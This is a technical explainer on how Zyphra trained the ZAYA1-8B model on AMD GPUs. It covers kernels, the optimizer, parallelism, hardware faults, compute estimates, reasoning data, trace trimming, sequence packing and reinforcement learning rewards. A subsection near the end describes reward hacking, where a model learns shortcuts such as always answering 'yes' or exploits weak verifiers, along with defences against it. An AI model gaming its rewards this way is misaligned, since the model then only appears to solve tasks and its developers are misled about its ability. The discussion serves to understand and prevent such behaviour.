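Processing several texts together and grouping the experts' multiplications makes up some of the difference. The number of tokens per expert changes from step to step, so Zyphra tuned for 128 to 384 tokens instead of exactly 256.

Normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through each layer, ran poorly when Zyphra simply converted Nvidia's kernel. It involves little arithmetic and spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory. Zyphra's replacement combines normalization with the preceding addition to the residual stream, so the GPU doesn't have to store the sum and read it back before normalizing it.

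The optimizer took more work. Zyphra used Muon for most of the model's matrices and the more common AdamW for the embedding, the convolutions and a few smaller parts. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, but Muon treats a matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the matrix's gradient and evens it out, so that the update acts about equally strongly in every direction instead of mostly in a few. To do so, it repeats one formula five times:

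*X* ← *a* *X* + *b* (*X* *X*ᵀ) *X* + *c* (*X* *X*ᵀ)² *X*

*X* starts as the averaged gradient, *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. Most of the computation goes into *X* *X*ᵀ and its square. Both results are symmetric, so the entry in row 3, column 7 equals the one in row 7, column 3. Zyphra's kernel computes one half and copies it to the other, which nearly halves the arithmetic for these two products.

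Muon also needs each matrix complete on one GPU, which conflicts with dividing the optimizer's data among GPUs to save memory. The version Zyphra started from, written for the Kimi models, gathered all the parameters on every GPU at each step, which temporarily undid most of the memory saving. Zyphra instead laid the parameters end to end and cut them into equal pieces, one per GPU. Only the matrices at the two ends of a piece can be incomplete, and a GPU gets the missing parts from its neighbours.

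Zyphra also changed how it saves checkpoints, the copies of the model and the optimizer's data from which training can restart. A full checkpoint is about 91 GB by the formula above, and four-fifths of that is optimizer data. Each GPU writes its own share, and training resumes before the files have finished writing to disk. Anthony and colleagues report that this made saving more than ten times faster than the simple method of collecting everything on one GPU first. They can also rearrange a checkpoint for a different number of GPUs, so that training can continue with fewer nodes after a failure.

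### Splitting long texts across GPUs

Longer texts need more memory for activations, so after pretraining Zyphra had to split each text across GPUs, a method called context parallelism. It used two GPUs per text at 32,000 tokens and eight, a full node, at 131,000.

Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so the second half of a text takes more work than the first. To divide the work evenly, Zyphra cut each text into twice as many pieces as there were GPUs and gave each GPU two of them. With two GPUs, for example, the four equal pieces require comparisons in the ratio 1:3:5:7. If one GPU takes the first and last pieces and the other takes the middle two, each does half the work.

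CCA's two convolutions together reach back two tokens, so the GPUs pass the last two tokens of each piece across the boundary. The delayed value head requires a similar exchange.

Anthony and colleagues split each 32,000-token sequence across two GPUs, against their own advice to split work over a whole node or not at all, since a pair has only one 64 GB/s link. CCA's compression probably made this practical, because the keys and values for half a sequence come to about 17 MB per layer, which the link can carry in about a quarter of a millisecond. They report that training at 32,000 tokens was about as efficient as at 4,000.

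### Faults during training

A training run on this many GPUs stops if one fails, so the frequency of faults affects how useful the hardware is. Anthony and colleagues regularly saw network connections drop and reset, which froze the run for 60 to 200 seconds, so they set long time limits to keep these pauses from crashing it. Other network errors required restarting a network card, or cleaning or replacing the part that connects it to the cable. The model's loss also jumped about once a week, which they eventually traced to a single faulty GPU that was corrupting data without reporting an error. Zyphra built a monitoring system, Aegis, that detects known faults, restarts the run and can replace a failed node through IBM's cloud.

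Millidge gave a more favorable account in AMD's case study, saying Zyphra had "zero problems with the AMD networking stack". He was describing the larger cluster of 192 nodes, so the network may have improved by then. The engineers' list of faults is better evidence than a customer testimonial for the period when Zyphra pretrained this model. Millidge also said that uninterrupted runs of 24 hours had become regular, many had lasted 48 hours, and one had lasted about 72.

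### How long training took and how much computation it used

The time per training step gives a rough estimate of the length of pretraining. In a calculation of whether the storage system could keep up, Anthony and colleagues give an observed time of 2.5 seconds for a step of 4,096 texts with 4,096 tokens each. For 12 trillion tokens of pretraining:

12 trillion ÷ (4,096 × 4,096) ≈ 715,000 steps

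715,000 × 2.5 seconds ≈ 21 days

If all 1,024 GPUs were in use, that is about 510,000 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out interruptions and all later stages. It fits the known dates, since Zyphra published the base model about 11 or 12 weeks after it got the cluster, and Millidge said it took about two weeks to reach stable training.

A standard rule for the amount of computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition when the model processes the token, and the other four go into computing gradients. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT together used about 13.9 trillion tokens, so Zyphra's figure of 0.76 billion active parameters gives

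6 × 0.76 billion × 13.9 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²² operations.

This is a low estimate because Zyphra's parameter count leaves out the output step. Including it raises the count to 1.29 billion parameters and the estimate to 1.1 × 10²³. The estimate also omits the comparisons between tokens in attention, which would add roughly 13% during pretraining and more on longer texts, and it does not include RL.

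The same numbers give a rough estimate of how well the training run used the hardware. At 2.5 seconds per step and 1.29 billion parameters, the cluster did about 52 petaflops of useful work (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). In its November 2025 post, Zyphra advertised "over 750 PFLOPs of real-world training performance". ZAYA1's training ran at about 7% of that speed, or about 8% with attention included. The advertised speed seems to come from a test described in a footnote to AMD's announcement of the base model. In that test, Zyphra trained a plain stack of matrix layers across all 128 nodes, without attention or routing.

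The gap may not be due to AMD's hardware. Small experts make it hard to keep any large GPU busy, and the optimizer and communication also take time. Zyphra's reports do not include a run of the same model on Nvidia chips, which would be needed to show how much of the gap came from the hardware. The reports support the claim that training on AMD worked, but they do not show that it was faster or cheaper than training on Nvidia.

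### How much of the training the AMD claim covers

In the technical report, Washbourne and colleagues say they used AMD's platform for the three training stages before RL. They list the MI300X as the "primary" training hardware. They describe the RL software in detail but do not name the chips it ran on.

The press release's statement that Zyphra pretrained the model "entirely on AMD hardware" is consistent with the GPUs and network cards used, but other parts of the cluster came from other companies. Each node had two Intel Xeon processors to run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs, although AMD makes competing processors, and the network switches came from Arista.

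In November 2025, AMD and Zyphra both described the base model, which had not gone through RL, as "trained entirely" on AMD hardware. The technical report does not describe ZAYA1-8B that way.

Later statements from the two companies make it more likely that RL also ran on AMD hardware, but do not prove it. AMD's case study lists only the same three stages and describes Zyphra as training models on "heterogeneous compute", meaning a mix of hardware. The strongest hint is a press release of May 11, 2026, in which Zyphra (2026) said that its releases of the previous week had shown AMD in use for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Of the models named in those releases, only ZAYA1-8B had gone through RL. But the press release's description of ZAYA1-8B mentions only pretraining on MI300X chips.

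RL made up a small share of the training tokens. Even if every response had been 50,000 tokens long, the RL stages would have produced about 190 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the total for the other stages. But RL is a different kind of workload, because some GPUs generate text while others update the model. If the RL stages ran on non-AMD hardware, ZAYA1-8B is not evidence that AMD's platform can handle that workload.

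### AMD as a platform for larger models

AMD and Zyphra present the run as proof that AMD's platform is ready for large-scale training. Anthony and colleagues, who include employees of Zyphra, AMD and IBM, call the platform "production-ready for frontier-scale training". Washbourne and colleagues make a narrower claim: that they validated the platform at the scale of ZAYA1-8B, and that larger models and more complicated ways of splitting them across GPUs remain to be tested.

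The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion. ZAYA1-8B fits on one GPU, so its training avoided some of the hardest problems in large-scale training and never needed expert parallelism. The measurements all come from Zyphra, AMD and IBM, which have a commercial interest in the platform.

Zyphra has since trained a larger model that tests some of what ZAYA1-8B left out. *ZAYA1-74B-Preview*, released in early May 2026, describes a model with 74 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. The weights alone take up 148 GB at 2 bytes each, so one MI300X could not hold both them and their gradients. Zyphra used both expert and context parallelism and trained the model on about 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations and Zyphra's parameter counts, this took about seven times as much computation as training ZAYA1-8B.

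The preview had not gone through RL, but Zyphra wrote that "full-scale RL on AMD" was under way. AMD's *Zyphra* (2026) lists a talk scheduled for July 23, 2026, that was to cover training the 74-billion-parameter model on MI300X chips and building an RL pipeline for it. This is clearer evidence of RL on AMD than anything Zyphra has published about ZAYA1-8B.

AMD has also trained its own model, Instella-MoE, released on July 24, 2026. It has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. According to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *AMD 發布以自家 GPU 訓練的開源 AI 模型* (2026), AMD trained it from scratch on MI300X and MI325X chips, in six stages that included RL. AMD published the training data and code, so outsiders can examine the process more closely than they can Zyphra's. Overlapping communication with computation during expert-parallel training made pretraining 12.7% faster.

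The software work that took up most of Zyphra's effort may be getting faster. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Anthropic's model wrote nearly all the kernels needed to process prompts for one model on AMD's newer MI355X chips. The job took about three days, whereas Anthropic would previously have expected it to take up to 12 months. Training also needs kernels for gradients and the optimizer, but these are the same kind of program.

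## Reasoning data from the first training phase

Zyphra trained ZAYA1-8B on longer texts with far more reasoning as it moved from pretraining to midtraining and SFT. Washbourne and colleagues list four phases before RL. The context window is the longest text the model could process at once.

| Phase | Window (tokens) | Training tokens | Main material | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, phase 1 | 4K | 8 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics, several languages | Not published |
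| Pretraining, phase 2 | 4K | 4 trillion | More code, mathematics, reasoning and instructions | Not published |
| Midtraining | 32K | 1.2 trillion | Reasoning, code, mathematics, long texts | 86.1% |
| SFT | 131K | 660 billion | Conversations, reasoning, code, instructions | 75.0% |

If the percentages refer to tokens, midtraining and SFT together contained about 1.5 trillion tokens of reasoning traces, or 11% of the total across all four phases. Pretraining added an unknown amount.

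The two Zyphra reports differ on when pretraining first included reasoning data. Washbourne and colleagues write that every phase included long reasoning traces. Anthony and colleagues, whose report on the same pretraining came out six months earlier, mention such traces only from phase 2 onward. Phase 1 may have contained only a few traces.

Anthony and colleagues also describe a phase missing from the later list. After pretraining on 12 trillion tokens, they trained on another 1 trillion while extending the context window from 4K to 32K and giving extra weight to naturally long texts such as books. They started the reasoning midtraining from a checkpoint saved before the base model's final "annealing" phase, so ZAYA1-8B may have been trained on up to a trillion more tokens than the table shows.

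### What the later mixtures contained

Washbourne and colleagues give the makeup of the last two phases by category:

| Category | Midtraining | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning traces | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Web, synthetic web and multilingual text | 5.7% | 9.8% |
| Naturally long texts | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Code | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Mathematics and science text | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Short instructions and examples | 1.4% | 1.2% |

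SFT is often a fairly short stage of training on example conversations. Zyphra's SFT stage was more than half the size of midtraining, and almost a tenth of its data was web text, so it looks more like a second round of midtraining with a longer context window. It also introduced tool use and training examples for Markovian RSA.

Washbourne and colleagues do not name the datasets in the tables. Elsewhere in the report, they mention two open datasets, OpenMathReasoning and rStar-Coder, as examples of what they used, along with their own puzzle data. They write that long traces come from "strong teacher models" but do not say which ones. Outsiders therefore cannot check the training data for benchmark problems, or tell how much of ZAYA1-8B's skill comes from imitating a particular stronger model.

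### The case for early reasoning data

Developers have usually taught reasoning after pretraining. Zyphra started earlier because of an experiment in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025). The experiment tested whether a model trained on reasoning data only from SFT onward can catch up with one trained on it during pretraining.

They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one only on ordinary text. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens. The first of these used a large, varied dataset whose answers averaged about 550 tokens, the second used a smaller set of careful traces averaging over 10,000 tokens, and the third used both. They then fine-tuned all four on the long traces, and fine-tuned a copy of the ordinary-text model twice as much.

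| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining (%) | Average after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the SFT | – | 34.0 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Short, varied answers | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The two columns use different benchmarks, so a lower number on the right does not mean that SFT made a model worse. One published table gives 26.6 for the first model after SFT, but that appears to be an average over three SFT datasets. The 29.9 comes from another of the paper's tables and uses the same SFT data as the other rows.)

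Doubling the SFT did not close the gap. Akter and colleagues then applied RL to the model with no early reasoning data and the one with both kinds. The model with both kinds averaged 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the other, and scored 34.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.0%.

This is good evidence that reasoning data in pretraining helps, but weaker evidence that the timing is what matters, because the models saw different amounts. Pretraining with reasoning data supplied 200 billion tokens of it, a fifth of the 1 trillion total. The standard SFT used 4.8 million examples, or about 50 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, so doubling it added only another 50 billion. The model given double the SFT to catch up still had less than half as much reasoning data as the others. An SFT stage the size of Zyphra's might have closed more of the gap.

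The results also support long traces, the kind Zyphra used, less strongly than they support reasoning data in general. Immediately after pretraining, long traces alone raised the average by 2.3 points, compared with 11.4 points for the short answers. After SFT, the model pretrained on long traces beat the one with doubled SFT by 2.5 points in mathematics but trailed it by 0.7 in science, and most of its overall lead came from code.

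The better argument for long traces is that adding them to the short answers made no difference after pretraining but raised scores by 4.2 points after SFT. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. The long traces were only a few percent of the combined dataset, so the gain is large for the amount of data, though it comes from comparing one pair of models. The test may also have underestimated the benefit of long traces, since the pretraining window of 8,192 tokens was too short for the average long trace.

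The experiment supports Zyphra's SFT mixture more directly. Across the three models that had seen reasoning in pretraining, SFT on long traces averaged 45.0%, compared with 31.5% for SFT on the short answers. Instruction following was worse with long traces, at 43.6% compared with 54.6%.

Reasoning traces also take up room that other text could use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, accept that early reasoning data helps and ask how much to include. They built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, which gives 512 facts of the form "relation *r* leads from *a* to *b*". They trained a small one-layer model on every fact by itself, but put only some facts in reasoning traces that chained several together. They then tested whether the model could use the remaining facts in a chain.

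A mixture of single facts and traces worked better than either alone. As the chains got longer, the best mixture generally had a larger share of single facts, because each long trace uses more of a fixed training budget. This result fits Zyphra's decision to begin with 8 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text and use traces heavily only later. But we can't use it to determine the right percentage of traces for a model like ZAYA1-8B, which is vastly larger and learns from much messier text.

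### Fitting a long trace into a short window

Traces from strong models often exceed 10,000 tokens, and some exceed 30,000, but Zyphra's pretraining context window held only 4,096. Dropping every trace that didn't fit would have lost most of the data. Keeping just the first 4,096 tokens would have removed the answers and trained the model on reasoning that never reaches a conclusion.

Washbourne and colleagues instead shortened the reasoning and kept the answer, a method they call answer-preserving trimming. For each example, the procedure is:

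1. If the whole example fits in the window, keep it unchanged.
2. If it doesn't fit, cut the end of the last reasoning block, just before the final answer, until the example fits.
3. If a conversation is still too long, delete the reasoning from the earlier turns but keep their answers, then repeat step 2.
4. If the answers alone are too long, discard the example.

Take a question of 300 tokens with 12,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 500. The question and answer use 800 of the 4,096 tokens, which leaves 3,296 for reasoning. The procedure keeps the first 3,296 tokens of the trace, deletes the other 8,704, and puts the complete answer directly after the cut. (The few tokens that mark where the reasoning starts and ends would reduce this slightly.)

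Step 3 applies when an earlier turn takes up too much of the 4,096-token window. Suppose a conversation has two questions of 200 tokens each, answers of 300 and 400 tokens, and reasoning blocks of 3,500 and 5,000 tokens. Removing the entire second reasoning block would still leave 4,600 tokens, which is too many. The procedure therefore deletes the first block, leaving 1,100 tokens of questions and answers and room for 2,996 tokens of the second block.

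Zyphra went back to the original data and trimmed it again whenever the window grew. The 12,800-token example above fits whole in the 32K window. An example with the same question and answer but 40,000 tokens of reasoning would keep 8% of its trace in pretraining, 80% in midtraining and all of it in SFT. Most of the reasoning datasets fit completely in the 131K window.

### What the model might learn from a missing ending

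Washbourne and colleagues cut the end of a trace because the beginning often contains the planning, where the model breaks up the problem and tries different approaches. They argue that the end mostly turns the chosen approach into an answer.

That description fits the last few hundred tokens, but the cut in the example above removes almost three-quarters of the trace. The missing part may well include the calculation that produced the answer. If so, training raises the probability of the correct answer before the model has derived it, which could teach the model to guess or to stop reasoning too soon.

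The harm may be limited. The answer section may include a short solution, so the model can do some of the missing work there. Answering from unfinished reasoning can also be useful. Some developers interrupt a model that is close to its length limit and make it answer. Washbourne and colleagues cite this technique as the one most similar to theirs.

They acknowledge that the jump from trimmed reasoning to answer is artificial, but they report that scores on reasoning tests stayed strong after pretraining and midtraining, and they found no failure that they could trace to the trimming. Anthony and colleagues published scores for the model after reasoning midtraining but before SFT or RL. It averaged 54.3% on AIME 2025, and at least one of its 64 attempts was correct on 84.5% of the problems.

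The model's strong results show that it learned to reason from its training data, but not whether trimming the traces helped. By the time it achieved them, it had gone through 1.2 trillion tokens of midtraining, mostly on traces that were complete or much less heavily cut, which could have repaired any damage from the 4K phases. To isolate the effect of trimming, Zyphra would have had to train otherwise identical models with different ways of shortening the traces and compare them before midtraining. The report doesn't include that comparison, or one with a model that saw no reasoning data in pretraining.

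Cutting the middle of a trace may work better. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on complete traces, on beginnings only, on endings only, and on both ends with the middle removed. The shortened versions all kept the same number of reasoning steps. Keeping both ends gave a higher average score than the complete traces, while keeping only the beginning or only the end made results worse or barely improved them.

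*EPiC* (2025) proposes a similar method that also keeps the beginning and end of each trace. Training on these shortened traces works about as well as training on full ones. It justifies the method partly on the grounds that the first and last steps are closest in meaning to the correct answer. This is weaker evidence for keeping the last steps, which can be close to the answer simply because they state it.

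This approach could keep the first and last 1,648 tokens of reasoning in the earlier example. There would still be a gap, but it would fall in the middle of the reasoning, and the text just before the answer would lead up to it. Both studies concern fine-tuning pretrained models, so the result might not carry over to pretraining. Still, they cast doubt on Zyphra's assumption that the end of the reasoning is the best part to cut.

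### Packing examples for SFT

Cutting examples caused a more visible problem in SFT. Examples vary in length, and a 131K window usually has room for several. The simplest way to fill the windows is to join all the examples into one stream and cut it every 131,072 tokens. Many examples are then split across two windows, so the second window starts with the end of an answer whose question is in the first.

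When Washbourne and colleagues trained models on such leftover endings, the models began to hallucinate. This is probably because the endings refer to facts and intermediate results that are missing from the text the model is given, so learning to reproduce them trains the model to make unsupported statements.

Zyphra avoided this by packing whole examples into each window where possible, using a method called best-fit decreasing. The software takes the examples from longest to shortest and puts each one in the window where it leaves the least empty space. If an example doesn't fit in any existing window, the software opens a new one.

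For instance, five examples of 90,000, 60,000, 50,000, 40,000 and 20,000 tokens fit into two windows. The 90,000-token and 60,000-token examples need separate windows. The 50,000-token example fits only with the 60,000-token one, the 40,000-token example then goes with the 90,000-token one, and the 20,000-token example fits in the space left beside the 60,000-token and 50,000-token ones. Both windows hold 130,000 tokens, so almost no space is wasted and every example stays whole. Before packing, Zyphra shortened or otherwise processed examples longer than a full window, using rules that depended on the dataset.

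## Reinforcement learning tasks and rewards

In each RL step, the software scored 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems. If all 16 rollouts for a problem succeeded or all 16 failed, none was better than the others, so the software discarded the group and sampled a replacement. Much of Zyphra's work therefore went into finding problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always.

Washbourne and colleagues ran four stages, with the third in two phases:

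| Stage | Steps | Problems | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning warmup | 232 | Puzzles, contest mathematics | Verifier |
| Puzzle curriculum | 400 | 400 adjustable puzzle types | Verifier |
| Mathematics and code, phase 1 | 384 | Even mix | Verifier |
| Mathematics and code, phase 2 | 464 | Mostly code | Verifier |
| Behavioral RL | 384 | Chat, instructions | Grading model, instruction checker |

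The first three stages total 1,480 steps, or about 3 million scored rollouts at 2,048 per step. The warmup and the mathematics-and-code stage also included prompts that give the model several partial solutions to combine, as practice for Markovian RSA.

### Warmup on puzzles and contest problems

The warmup was meant to get the model used to long rollouts that end in a checkable answer. Of its 84,604 problems, 69% were puzzles from the Reasoning Gym, Reasoning Core and Enigmata collections, and 31% were contest mathematics. Zyphra kept only problems with an earlier pass rate of 75% or less, and most had much lower pass rates. The warmup ran for 232 steps of 128 problems each, or about 30,000 problems, so the model trained on roughly a third of the set.

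For mathematics, the verifier converted the final answer to a standard form and compared it with the correct one. Each puzzle type had its own checking program. About one in ten responses was longer than 30,000 tokens. Halfway through the stage, Zyphra raised the length limit from 65,000 to 81,920 tokens.

### Puzzles that adjust to the model

The second stage used RLVE-Gym, a set of 400 hand-written puzzle environments from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Each environment is a program that generates an unlimited number of problems and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, filling in a Sudoku grid, and finding a path that visits every point of a network once. The model cannot run code, so it has to work through them by reasoning.

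Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The Sudoku environment, for example, makes a puzzle by blanking cells in a completed grid, then checks the model's answer against the rules without solving the puzzle.

Every environment has a difficulty level, such as the length of the list to sort. In the original design, each environment starts at level 0 and moves up one level when the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the highest level reached so far. It never moves down. Zyphra instead started each environment near the level where the model solved half the problems, and allowed the level to fall.

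A search over levels found the starting point. It assumed that the pass rate at level *d* follows a falling S-shaped curve:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − μ)/*s*))

Here μ is the level with a 50% pass rate and *s* sets how gradually the curve falls. The software kept a pool of candidate curves for each environment and picked one at random, favouring those that had predicted well so far. It then tested the model at or near that curve's μ and reweighted all the candidates by how well they predicted the result. Suppose one candidate has μ = 10 and another μ = 14, both with *s* = 2. At level 10 they predict pass rates of 50% and 88%. If the model solves 8 out of 16, that result is about a thousand times as likely under the first curve, so the second loses almost all its weight.

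The search had to cover a wide range because the model could solve some environments beyond level 100 but rarely solved others even at level 0.

During training, the level rose by one when more than 70% of a group at the current level succeeded (at least 12 out of 16) and fell by one when all 16 failed. This rule can let the pass rate fall below 50%. If every problem at a level were equally hard and the model solved half of them, a group would have about a 4% chance of 12 or more successes and almost no chance of none. The level would therefore rise even if the model did not improve, until the pass rate reached about 35%, where rises and falls are equally likely. Each environment supplied about 128 groups during the stage, enough for a few of these chance rises. The effect is probably harmless, since a group with a 35% pass rate still has plenty of successes and failures to compare.

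There is good evidence that this kind of training carries over to other problems. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under its original RL and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six mathematics, code and logic benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training used more than three times as much computation and raised the average by only 0.49 points. In separate experiments, models trained on more environments, up to 256, consistently scored higher on 50 environments that were not used in training. Zyphra has not published a comparison of its own difficulty rule with the original.

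### Mathematics and three code tasks

Washbourne and colleagues describe the third stage as the main one for building ability. It used fewer problems than the warmup (18,656 in the first phase and 12,092 in the second), so the model must have seen many of them several times. Code made up 54% of the first phase and 58% of the second.

Many of the code problems were new tasks built from old programming-contest problems. A contest problem comes with a description, test cases, programs the judges accepted and often some they rejected. For example, the problem might be to find the largest sum of any two numbers in a list of whole numbers. An accepted program might sort the list and add the last two numbers. A rejected program might start with a best sum of 0 and replace it whenever it finds a larger one, so it wrongly returns 0 when every sum is negative.

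In the prediction task, the model receives the accepted program and an input, such as 3, 9, 4, and must predict the output, 13. In the reverse task, the model receives the program and the output 13 and must propose an input. The verifier runs the program on that input to check whether the output is 13, so the list 6, 7 would earn the same reward as 3, 9, 4.

Another task is to rebuild a program from tests. The model receives a description, the input and output format, and a few examples, then writes a program. The verifier runs the program on tests the model has not seen.

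The last task, falsification, is to find an input for which a faulty program gives the wrong answer. Here the list −5, −2 would work, because the correct answer is −7 and the rejected program prints 0. The verifier checks that the input is allowed and that the faulty program gets it wrong.

With these tasks, Zyphra can make several exercises from each contest problem, including some that use the rejected programs. The tasks also train skills that ordinary contest problems test only indirectly, such as tracing a program's execution and coming up with edge cases.

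### Chat and instructions

Zyphra left behavioral RL until last so that it could establish the model's mathematics and code skills before adjusting its style. This stage began with one pass over 80,000 chat prompts, in which a reward model graded the responses. Zyphra then ran two rounds of training on instruction following, one with simple instructions and one with harder ones similar to those in IFBench, a benchmark it also reports scores on.

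In the instruction rounds, a program first checked whether each response followed the instruction. Responses that failed scored zero, and the reward model graded the rest. Without this check, a well-written 300-word response could earn a high score when the user had asked for 100 words.

The published numbers for this stage are not quite consistent. At 128 prompts per step, 384 steps cover about 49,000 prompts, but the chat round alone has 80,000. Either each step used more than one batch, or the count of 384 steps is incomplete.

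### How much each answer counts

A rollout's advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from it. In the first three stages, Zyphra calculated it with a method called MaxRL:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group mean

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the group mean is the share of the 16 rollouts that were correct. If 4 were correct, the mean is 0.25 and each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. If 12 were correct, each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75)/0.75 = 1/3, while a wrong rollout always gets −1.

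GRPO, the most widely used method for this kind of training, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards instead. Zyphra used it only for behavioral RL. The two methods differ most when successes or failures are rare:

| Correct out of 16 | MaxRL: correct | MaxRL: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
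| 15 | 0.07 | −1 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

GRPO gives the correct answers in a group a total weight of about 6.9, whether there are 4 or 12 of them. With MaxRL, the total is 12 when 4 answers are correct and 4 when 12 are correct, so the harder problem counts three times as much as the easier one.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula from a different goal for training. Ordinary RL maximizes the pass rate *p*, averaged over problems. They proposed maximizing its logarithm, for which going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 40% to 80%. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

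log *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the probability that *k* attempts all fail. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues proved that dividing by the group mean includes more terms as the number of rollouts grows. With 16 rollouts, the version Zyphra uses includes the first 15 terms.

They also compared MaxRL with GRPO by training two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. Its advantage was larger when the models had many attempts at each problem. In the best case, a model trained with MaxRL needed about a twentieth as many attempts as one trained with GRPO to reach the same success rate.

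The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that every rollout comes from the current version of the model. Zyphra trained asynchronously, so some rollouts came from a version up to two updates old. It also added a reward for length. With these changes, the formula still favors hard problems, but the proof's exact guarantee no longer applies.

### The reward for shorter solutions

Long reasoning costs time and money, so Zyphra gave short correct answers a bonus and long ones a penalty in the first three stages:

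bonus = *c* × *p* × (½ − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min))

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ_min is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, and ℓ_max is a fixed upper length. The fraction stays between 0 and 1, and correct answers nearly as short as the shortest get the full bonus. The strength *c* started small in the warmup and reached 1 in the mathematics and code stage. Multiplying by the pass rate *p* makes length matter less on hard problems.

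The adjustment applies only to correct answers, and only when the group contains at least two of them. The group's pass rate must also be close to the model's best on that kind of problem, so that training does not shorten the reasoning while the model is still performing poorly.

Zyphra has not published ℓ_max, so suppose it is 80,000 tokens, with a shortest correct answer of 20,000 and *c* at 1. When 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, the shortest gets a bonus of 0.75 × ½ = 0.375. An answer of 50,000 tokens is halfway along the range and gets nothing, and one of 80,000 loses 0.375. Adding these to the reward in the MaxRL formula, with the group mean unchanged, gives the following advantages for a correct answer:

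| Length (tokens) | 4 of 16 correct | 12 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 2.5 | −0.17 |

Training strongly encourages even the longest correct answer on the harder problem, but slightly discourages it on the easier one. When *c* is 1, training discourages the longest correct answer whenever the pass rate *p* is above two-thirds, because 1 − *p*/2 is then less than *p*. Washbourne and colleagues report that the length reward did not reduce accuracy in their training runs, but they give no comparison with a run that lacked it.

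### Faulty verifiers and reward hacking

A model trained with RL learns whatever earns the reward, including shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the answer to most of the yes-or-no puzzles in a set is "yes", a model can be rewarded on most of them by always answering "yes", without any reasoning.

Washbourne and colleagues found that verifier quality mattered more as the model improved. Early on, the model makes so many real mistakes that a few grading errors hardly matter. Later, grading errors can account for most of the remaining difference between rollouts. The team could usually trace stalled progress to problems that were too easy or practically impossible within the length limit, or to flaws in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

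Zyphra's choice of MaxRL makes false acceptances on hard problems especially harmful, for example when a weak set of tests passes a program that doesn't work. If a verifier wrongly accepts one answer to a problem that the model cannot solve, that answer gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. If it wrongly rejects one of 16 correct answers, that answer gets −1, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

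Between major stages, Zyphra ran the current model on its problem sets and removed the problems that had become too easy. It also checked rollouts for repetition by compressing them in chunks, since repetitive text compresses very well. If any chunk shrank to less than 5% of its original size, the whole rollout got zero reward, even if its final answer was correct.

Apart from that check, the mathematics verifiers graded only the final answer, as the contests do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced reward hacking. A program could check every step of their artificial arithmetic problems, which is much harder to do for contest mathematics.

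### The total gain from reinforcement learning

Washbourne and colleagues tested the model before and after the four stages with the same settings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | Final model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Mathematics | 68.3 | 89.1 | 20.8 |
| HMMT 2026 | Mathematics | 39.2 | 71.6 | 32.4 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | Programming | 54.8 | 64.8 | 10.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 59.3 | 71.0 | 11.7 |
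| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 70.1 | 74.2 | 4.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.6 | 85.6 | 19.0 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 30.2 | 52.6 | 22.4 |
| EQBench | Emotional understanding | 57.8 | 73.0 | 15.2 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Writing | 46.7 | 63.0 | 16.3 |
| BFCL-v4 | Tool use | 33.4 | 40.5 | 7.1 |
| τ² | Tool use in conversation | 32.9 | 36.3 | 3.4 |

The share of failed attempts on HMMT 2026 fell from 60.8% to 28.4%. Programming improved much less, although code made up more than half of the longest stage. Tool use improved only slightly, which is unsurprising because no stage trained the model to use tools over several turns.

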